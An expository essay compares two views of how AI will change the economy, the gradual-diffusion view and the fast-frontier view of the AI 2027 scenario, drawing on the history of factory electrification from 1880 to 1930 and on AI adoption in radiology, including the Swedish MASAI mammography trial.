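# Diffusion and frontier capability as drivers of AI's long-run impact

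## The two views and the stages between a model and its effects

By most accounts, artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology like electricity, meaning that it keeps improving, is useful in most sectors and leads to further inventions there. Researchers disagree about what will determine the timing, size and character of its long-run effects. On the diffusion view, these depend mostly on how people, firms and governments adopt the technology and reorganize their work around it. On the frontier view, they depend on what the most capable systems can do, because sufficiently capable systems will overcome or bypass the usual obstacles.

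Two publications from April 2025 became the usual reference points. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for the diffusion view and was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the best-known statement of the frontier view, written as a fictional but heavily footnoted history of the next few years.

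Frontier capability is what the most capable AI systems of the day can do, whether or not anyone outside the developer uses them. Deployment makes a capability available to users, for example by adding it to a product, and can take an afternoon. Adoption is use by a person or organisation, counted as yes or no, so a lawyer who tried a chatbot once and a lawyer who works in one all day both count as adopters. They differ in intensity of use, which is how much of an adopter's work the technology does, for example as a share of hours. Diffusion is the wider process by which a technology spreads through an economy or society and people make changes to use it well. Its late stage is institutional embedding, in which procedures, jobs, laws and budgets develop around the technology and come to depend on it.

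A model can be deployed long before many people use it. OpenAI's "thinking" models work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after they arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A change to the product, a switch that chose the model automatically, raised the figure dramatically.

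Economists look for the end result in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If output grows by 3 per cent in a year while labour and capital together grow by 2 per cent, total factor productivity has risen by about 1 per cent. The measure is a remainder that includes the effects of whatever else changed that year, so economists cannot tell from it which technology raised output.

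### From a model to a changed profession

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and structural adaptation. The last two together make up diffusion. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A model that can draft legal briefs, the written arguments lawyers file with a court, shows how the stages differ.

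The first stage is the invention of a method, as when someone trains a language model and finds that it can produce a passable legal brief. Researchers track this stage with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring rule, but these can miss important abilities. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent of test takers on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. Briefs are harder to score than a task like sorting legal requests by area of law, because there is no single correct brief and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Yet the ability to write briefs would change the profession far more than the ability to sort requests. The essay says that invention is slowed by hardware, cost and herding, in which researchers crowd around popular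 ideas and neglect others, as the field did with neural networks for decades.

A law firm cannot do much with a model alone. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the next stage with a legal research tool that runs on a new model. The tool's developer has to deal with hallucinations, which are fluent falsehoods such as citations of nonexistent cases. If the tool gets nineteen briefs right but invents a precedent in the twentieth, it is capable, but a lawyer still has to check all twenty. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck based on the essay, lists this gap between capability and reliability as a speed limit on products, along with the "last mile problem". Another obstacle is that much of the firm's knowledge is tacit, so no model can learn it from documents, and privacy concerns make firms reluctant to share the rest with an AI company.

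The right measure for a product is an uplift study, which tests what professionals achieve with the tool in realistic work. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted such studies as showing mostly modest gains, with AI helping professionals more than replacing them. Models have changed a great deal in the year and a half since then, but the framework does not depend on that interpretation.

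The next stage is early adoption, when individual lawyers begin to use the tool. They have to learn which drafts to trust and which habits to change, and safety rules slow them further where errors could do serious harm. Surveys measure this stage, but counting only users is misleading because it leaves out how much they use the tool. The survey that found 40 per cent of American adults using generative AI in August 2024 implied that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

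Structural adaptation means that the firm, and eventually the courts, change how they work to make use of the tool. For briefs, this might mean charging by the case instead of by the hour, training junior lawyers on something other than first drafts, deciding who is responsible for an invented precedent, and perhaps adopting new filing rules. These are guesses, but American factories had to make comparably deep changes to get much out of electric motors, and that took decades. The speed of this stage depends on organisation, law and custom, and the evidence for it has to come from economic indicators such as productivity.

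Even then the gain may not show up. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter argues that competition in legal services is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race with little value to society. If both sides in a lawsuit file three times as many pages, the judge still has to read them, and so becomes the bottleneck, the step that limits total output however much the others improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people no longer have to wait for access to new technology as they once did. In the 1990s, people waited for computers and internet connections to become affordable, and meanwhile gained some experience with them at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature now reaches everyone at once. They think this has made diffusion slightly faster, but that it feels dramatically faster because everyone now has to decide repeatedly whether to use the latest feature.

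### When AI research speeds itself up

*AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which focuses its models mainly on AI research. In early 2026 the models let the company make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it could without them. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", a system that can do the best engineer's coding faster and more cheaply. In August it has a system that outperforms people at every cognitive part of AI research. By December, in the darker of the story's two endings, it has one that far exceeds the best human at every cognitive task. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve their successors, which then speed up further progress.

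In *AI 2027*, ordinary diffusion continues for some time. In late 2026 the US Department of Defense wants more of OpenBrain's models, but procurement rules delay this. Many of the most important events of 2027, however, happen before the public has used the systems involved. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in house, Chinese spies steal one of them, and the White House asks the Pentagon for plans to attack Chinese data centres. None of this requires organisations such as law firms to change their procedures. Later, the systems help institutions that would otherwise cause delays to work faster. Inference Magazine's review of the scenario quotes the more hopeful ending, in which superintelligent bureaucrats help the American drug regulator approve cures at unprecedented speed.

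The scenario in *AI 2027* is not evidence that events will go this way, and it is presented as one of many possible futures. *AI 2027* extrapolates the years to 2026 from trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and warns that uncertainty grows substantially after that. It estimates that the climb during 2027 from a good research engineer to a system better than all humans at everything could run about five times slower or faster. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

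*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, is open about how much its argument depends on a self-improvement loop. The group expects the loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what AI cannot do become moot. Figures on how slowly lawyers change their habits would then be irrelevant. If the group is wrong about the loop, its reply leaves the case for the four speed limits largely intact.

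### How soon, how large, and where policy can act

Arguments about AI's impact tend to conflate three questions: how soon the effects will come, how large they will become, and where policy can influence them most. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

Timing causes the most confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed operationally, and when society begins to change measurably. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform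 humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is not a reliable measure of diffusion, because the report also finds that answers shift a good deal with the wording of the question. It adds that past delays may not recur, because software spreads through the cloud almost instantly and a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

The two camps disagree less about the size of AI's effects than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity, and they expect that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work. A person can consistently believe that the effects will be both slow and enormous. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the word "normal" because broad automation of what people do for a living would be highly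 abnormal at any pace. This is a fair complaint about the label, but it doesn't challenge the claim about speed.

Choosing the wrong view would do the most harm in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and risks arise in deployment, so they want effort to go there, above all into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm of any origin. Many of their measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help under either view, but others would not. They favour competition among developers, including the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run, and they admit that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who expects the events of *AI 2027* would want to act on the developer before deployment, and would regard publishing a model as irreversible.

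Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing between the two views by policy area. In their view, security measures should follow capability, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it, while labour and education policy can wait for changes that economists can observe. This seems sensible, and it means someone could accept the diffusion view for wages and reject it for cyberattacks.

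### Whether the diffusion view could turn out wrong

Some critics complain that the diffusion view fits almost any outcome, since it can attribute ten years of little change to slow diffusion and compare great change to electricity. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter grants part of this, saying that its thesis is a very weak claim and "almost tautological" in the eyes of many readers. It says it is defending a causal framework, with particular forecasts secondary. In that framework, a long chain runs from capability to effects on society, benefits and risks arise when a system is deployed rather than when it is developed, and many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. The newsletter accordingly gave little weight to the converts it gained from disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025, and it says that a breakthrough tomorrow should not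 change supporters' minds either.

This means that news about capability doesn't count against the view, which was never about capability. It is less clear what would count against it. Its proponents answer that the parts of the framework depend on one another, so if it fails, it will probably fail as a whole. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

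That is a real commitment, and the original essay makes others that can be tested, at least in principle. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. But "wholesale" is hard to reconcile with another remark in the same newsletter, that the economic and safety arguments hardly overlap and a reader can coherently accept one without the other. If so, one argument can also fail without the other. A harmful system that never left its developer's servers would seriously undermine the claim that risks arise at deployment, but it would not be evidence about how fast law firms reorganise.

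### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025 several of the people involved met at a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan, Kapoor, three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini published in Asterisk in November 2025.

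Most of it depends on strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply, including learning and adapting to new tasks. Both groups agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. When a system automates one task, people move to another. When it automates part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress accelerates, but not dramatically. Industries hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build new procedures. (The *AI 2027* authors add in a footnote that this might stop being true somewhat before the first strong AGI.) Both groups also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. By definition, such a system would be better than people at moving to the next task, so people could no longer adjust in the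 usual way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

The groups also agree that the diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits, helps people learn what the systems can and cannot do, and may help defenders. They agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They expect AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, matching or exceeding expert humans, possibly by 2027 or 2028. But they also find it quite conceivable that in late 2029 an AI system still could not reliably book a flight to Paris.

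The benchmark forecast looks accurate so far. One of the tests it names is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that humans can all solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier score was about half a per cent. By September the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with added software features that OpenAI had designed for managing context. The second score reflects the software around the model as much as the model itself, which is roughly the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between inventions and products.

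METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different measure called the time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. As of May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

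The two sides still disagree about how much such scores mean. All the signatories see a gap between benchmarks and usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is so wide that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* treats the gap as narrower and uses some benchmarks of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

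When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By the joint statement, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, close to the four months that *AI 2027* took from METR's early data.

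### The laboratory or the world

The groups' remaining disagreement is whether anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can. In the Asterisk statement, they treat strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, one that a developer could reach only through a long feedback loop with the real world.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the self-driving car. Better driving allowed more realistic trips, which produced better data for improving the driving further. This took more than two decades because nobody could safely let an untested car drive a million miles. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess through a similar loop by playing against itself, and it surpassed every human within hours because losing a game did no harm. They expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess. Learning to practise law well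 would take real clients and judges, and learning economic policy would take experiments on populations, which societies will not and should not allow to multiply at the speed of software.

*AI 2027* could accept nearly all of this and still reach a different conclusion, because its argument needs only one occupation, AI research, to resemble chess. AI research happens largely on computers, and a company can run experiments on its own chips and score many of the results automatically. In the scenario, OpenBrain is held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments and hardly at all by the outside world. Once research is automated, the systems find ways to learn from far less data, so they would need fewer rounds of slow feedback from the world. No one has yet shown whether that last step would work.

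In a comment on the joint statement, a reader argues that even if AI does need feedback from the world, it already gets a lot of it from sensors and from the systems people use every day. If that is right, diffusion helps produce frontier capability, and a developer with many users would have an advantage in research too. The feedback loop would also slow progress less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, at least for work where users can tell a good result from a bad one. Users can quickly tell whether a flight was booked correctly, but finding out whether a legal brief was good may take a year and an appeal.

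## Electric motors in American factories, 1880–1930

Economists who expect AI's effects to take decades often cite the electric motor as a precedent. Electric motors probably first drove machinery in an American factory in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David brought this episode into the debate about computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David pointed out that someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. At that time electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

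Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed what happened inside the factories from what engineers and managers wrote at the time.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. Leather belts carried its motion to line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. More belts passed through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. Each line shaft turned shorter countershafts alongside it, and a belt ran down from a countershaft to each machine. To start a loom or a lathe, the operator pulled a lever that moved the belt from a free-spinning pulley to one that turned the machine.

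The engine turned all the shafts from morning to night, however few machines were in use. Estimates from the period suggest that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop work in a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when this did not suit the order of the work.

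The first factories to use electric motors kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement ran 1,200 looms and another ran 500, both through the old shafts. The current came by wire from a dam upriver, so a factory no longer had to stand next to its source of water power. Small workshops could also save money by switching to motors, because small steam engines burned far more coal than large ones for the same work. But a large factory still lost power in the shafts and had to arrange its machines around them. Cheaper power could not have changed much by itself, because fuel or electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product. A factory that cut its power bill by a quarter would have lowered its total costs by less than 1 per cent.

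In the 1890s some engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, which was probably the first large example, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. With group drive, one department could work at night while the rest of the plant was shut down, and a firm could build a workshop at right angles to the main building. Factories that switched to it typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal.

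The last step, unit drive, put a separate motor on each machine. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines because machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment. A shared motor could therefore be fairly small, while separate motors for the same machines often needed five to seven times as much total capacity. Even after savings on shafts and the heavy roofs that supported them, unit drive usually cost somewhat more to install.

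Giving each machine its own motor was worth the money because it let firms rearrange the factory. Without shafts overhead, a firm could place machines in the order the work reached them, so that workers carried material shorter distances. It could run travelling cranes through the space the belts had occupied, and bring portable tools to a heavy workpiece. Machines ran at a steadier speed, and the air had less grease and dust in it. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or halting production. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that firms could now put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafting. Material could move through such a building in a line from one end to the other.

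In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers, saying that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures came from satisfied customers, and Crocker had helped found a company that made electric motors, so they are probably too high. Even so, they explain why managers stopped caring about the coal bill. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

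### The surge of the 1920s

The following figures come from Devine's 1982 research memorandum, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The two productivity columns are indexes (1879 = 100).

| Year | Share of power for machinery from electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
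| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour was still growing at about its old rate and output per unit of capital was still falling. Over the next ten years factories raised their output by 64 per cent, with about 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital.

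David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Such a broad acceleration suggests a common cause, because a few separate inventions would have helped only a few industries.

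The table does not show how much of the electric power went through unit drive, because it also includes the large motors that turned old shafts. Nobody collected separate figures for the two. Devine inferred from the engineering debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. That timing fits the surge well. David and Wright also found that the industries that electrified most tended to have the largest gains in output per unit of capital, and that this relationship grew stronger during the 1920s. This is only a correlation, and fast-growing industries may have been buying motors and new buildings at the same time for other reasons.

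### The productivity J-curve

A firm that rebuilds its factory, retrains its staff or writes new procedures pays first and benefits later. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning spending without which a new technology yields little. When employees spend a month redesigning the work, statisticians count their hours as an input. They mostly do not count the new design as an output, because nobody sells it, even though it is an asset the firm will use for years. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early years of a general-purpose technology and overstate it later, when firms collect the benefits. Over time, the gap between measured and true productivity roughly follows the shape of a J.

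Their model deals with growth rates for a whole economy, but a simplified version for one firm shows the mechanism:

measured productivity = Y / X

true productivity = (Y + N) / (X + S)

Here Y is the output that statisticians count, and X is the labour and capital they count. N is the value of the reorganisation work done this year, and S is the value of the services the firm gets this year from earlier reorganisation. Measured productivity is too low when N/Y is larger than S/X, and too high when it is smaller.

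Suppose a firm has 100 units of labour and capital every year and normally produces 100 units of goods. For two years it moves a tenth of its labour and capital from production to reorganising the factory. Each 10 units of this work provide 2 units of services every year, starting the following year.

| Year | Goods (Y) | Reorganisation (N) | Counted inputs (X) | Services of past reorganisation (S) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
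|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The firm has built something useful and then used it. An economist would wrongly conclude in year 1 that the new technology had made the firm 10 per cent less productive, and in year 3 would wrongly report a 13 per cent jump in productivity. If the technology were also better than the old one, the last column would rise too, but by less than the measured jump.

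Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3 per cent higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. If they are right, official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. It would also mean that, decades after firms began buying computers, the economy had not yet reached the part of the curve where official statistics overstate growth. The size of the correction depends on how one values assets that nobody bought or sold. The effect of AI was small but growing when they wrote.

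There is also evidence from individual factories. In 2025 Kristina McElheran and co-authors studied American manufacturers' use of AI with data that the Census Bureau collected for 2017 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. Factories that adopted AI lost productivity and profit in the short run, and older businesses lost the most. Earlier adopters later grew faster, at least those that survived, which makes the later part of the curve look somewhat better than it was for adopters as a whole. Not all of the early loss was hidden investment, either. Some older factories abandoned structured management practices when they brought in AI, and that accounts for part of their losses. A factory that has become worse at managing itself has a real problem, which better statistics would not remove. (Figures for American firms since then belong to a separate body of evidence.)

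The J-curve seems to explain only part of what happened with electricity. Productivity grew slowly in the decades before 1919 because most factories still worked in the old way, running machines from shafts. They had not yet begun the reorganisation whose large, uncounted expense would explain the slow growth under the J-curve. Some of the productivity surge in the 1920s may have been a return on earlier, uncounted work, though nobody seems to have estimated how much.

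### Why it took forty years

Much of the delay came from the equipment. Early motors ran on direct current and gave off sparks, which were dangerous in a mill full of lint. Westinghouse began selling a simpler and cheaper alternating-current motor in 1892, but operators could not easily vary its speed. That mattered less as manufacturers bought more specialised machines, each of which needed only a narrow range of speeds.

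The machines had to change too. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build them for direct connection to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57 per cent of it from power companies, which had grown quickly thanks to steam turbines, long-distance transmission and mergers. David and Wright date the real momentum of electrification to the years after 1914–17, when the price of purchased power fell substantially. They also give some of the credit to state regulation, which freed the companies from control by individual towns and let them build regional networks.

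A firm with a working factory had little reason to tear it down, even when cheap power was available. David and Wright think this explains much of the slow adoption before the 1920s, when good conditions for investment led firms to build new plants. Devine notes that power companies had more success with firms putting up new buildings than with those that already generated their own electricity.

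Manufacturers also had to learn what to do with the motors. For years they thought of electricity as a convenient way to bring power to a factory, and only later as a way to distribute power inside it. Installing unit drive did not automatically raise productivity, so power companies sold advice along with electricity. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

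Hardware probably caused most of the forty-year delay, if hardware includes old buildings. This is a rough guess based on the dates, because nobody has divided the delay into a share for hardware and a share for reorganisation. Until the early 1890s the motors weren't good enough. By 1901 some firms were using unit drive and reporting large gains, so the main idea was available, but for most of the next twenty years other firms lacked cheap power, suitable machines or a reason to replace their buildings. Once they had all three, most of the productivity gain came within a decade. Britain built its national grid later, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as those in the United States.

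This division is imprecise, though. Replacing a building is profitable only if someone knows how to design a better one, and people learned how to do that partly from the first firms to try. If engineers had understood the advantages of a new layout in 1885, some firms might have scrapped their old plants sooner.

AI does not face most of these obstacles. Users reach it over networks and devices they already have, and providers are mainly responsible for the data centres and power supplies it needs. A customer can switch to a better model without replacing a building. The closest equivalent to the old factory is probably a firm's existing software, records and contracts, which firms are also reluctant to replace while they still work well enough. Firms still have to redesign their work around AI, although AI systems might do some of this themselves. If hardware did cause most of the delay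 in electrification, forty years is a poor forecast for AI, even if David was right about the factories.

Adoption lags across many technologies also point towards a faster pace. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long countries took to begin using 15 technologies after their invention. The average was 45 years across 166 countries and two centuries. Countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, and this acceleration began long before computers.

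But the adoption lag ends when a country starts to use a technology. American factories reached that point in 1883, and the forty years of waiting came afterwards. Shorter adoption lags are therefore weak evidence that firms now reorganise faster.

### Objections to the comparison

The economist Jack Triplett argued in 1998 that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that electricity's timescale was irrelevant to computers. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, replied with estimates by another economist, Daniel Sichel. The real price of computer services fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993, and that of electric power by 7.0 per cent a year between 1899 and 1948. But David found it odd to compare six years with half a century. When he chose a period equally early in the history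 of electricity, 1892 to 1902, the fall was only 1.3 per cent a year, so Triplett was right about early prices.

David also defended the comparison between computers and electric motors on the speed of adoption. Electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5 to 38 per cent of the power used in factories. Computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services that businesses get from all their equipment. David thought it unfair to compare these figures, because those for computers allow for improvements in quality and those for motors do not. He preferred to use the motors that drove machines on the factory floor. Their share of factory power grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and the computer share grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997.

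This match is weaker than it looks. David used estimates of computer services that ended in 1992 and extrapolated from there. The computer share also started near zero, so a small change in the starting figure would alter the growth rate substantially.

Electricity may also deserve less of the credit than this account gives it. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used citations to patents from the 1920s to test whether electrical inventions had the broad influence expected of a general-purpose technology. By their measure of generality, electrical patents scored lower than patents in other fields. This is weak evidence about factory layouts, which firms could change without patenting anything, but it counts against treating electricity as the source of most other progress at the time.

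In later work with Wright, David argues that the surge came from electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe, two largely independent developments that coincided. Immigration had brought more than a million people a year to the United States in the decade before 1914. War interrupted it, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 then closed it off. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to the general price level, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and workers changed jobs less often, which suited factories where one unreliable person could hold up a whole line. More Americans had also finished high school, which employers took as a sign that a worker could learn new routines.

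If David and Wright are right, electric motors might have produced a smaller or later productivity surge in a country with cheap labour and high turnover. Their account also makes it harder to use this history to predict when AI will raise productivity, because the timing of the surge depended partly on a war and on immigration law. David and Wright warn against such predictions anyway. They think the dynamo's history is a good reason not to be disappointed too early when a new technology fails to raise productivity, but no reason to predict that it eventually will.

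## AI in radiology since 2016

Electric motors changed little in American factories for decades, until cheap power and suitable machines became available. Radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, had far fewer obstacles to adopting AI. Hospitals had digitised most of their images years earlier, and much of the work is spotting patterns in them, which neural networks do well. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now".

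In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Yet that year American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, 4 per cent more than the year before, and the field's vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48 per cent more than in 2015.

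By one 2024 estimate, about 48 per cent of American radiologists used AI. That figure counts any level of use, and intensity of use seems to be low. In *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers*, radiologists told CNN that they use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports. In a 2025 survey, only 19 per cent of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI reported a high degree of success.

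### From an accurate model to a changed service

Most cleared models look for one finding in one kind of image. A hospital that wants to check chest scans for lung nodules and broken ribs may need two models, and it would need dozens to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of American scans. A general model that could describe everything in a scan would remove the need for so many separate models.

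Accuracy also tends to drop, by as much as 20 percentage points, when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's images. Scanners differ, and developers usually leave blurred images and doubtful diagnoses out of the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Developers often miss such problems. Of the models in 2024 with a reported number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tested at only one hospital. Training on more varied images should help, though a careful hospital would want to test even a very good model on its own scanners.

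The FDA has two routes for imaging software. If a doctor will read the scan and sign the report, the maker only has to show that the software performs as well as tools already on sale. Software that works alone must also reject any scan it cannot handle, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products cleared to work alone. It is only for adults not already diagnosed with this damage, and it refers them to a specialist if glare or poor focus makes the photograph unusable. A more capable model could meet this standard more easily, but Mousa writes that developers need new approval whenever they retrain a model, so hospitals would still get improvements late.

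Someone also has to pay when the software is wrong. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Their contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR avoided this restriction by agreeing to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they follow the label. Better accuracy would make such promises cheaper, so liability is partly a capability problem. But better accuracy would not settle who bears the loss, and insurers would probably want years of claims data before changing their terms.

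Payment rules can speed up adoption as well as slow it down. In 1998 the FDA approved early software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74 per cent of the country's mammograms, though it did little good. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it did 20 per cent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group working without them found 68 per cent. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

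Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time on it and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. On those figures, software that did all the reading perfectly would free about a third of their time. A reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read, which makes them easier to replace than the average suggests. A general model might also take over some of the other work, such as checking whether a doctor has ordered the right scan, though it could less easily take over talking to worried patients.

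### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can change radiology services comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and the program also marked suspicious areas for them.

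*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports what the screening found. The last column of the table counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Its figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

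| Group | Women | Readings by radiologists | Women recalled | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI support | 53,043 | 61,248 | 1,110 | 338 | 82 |
| Double reading | 52,872 | 109,692 | 1,027 | 262 | 93 |

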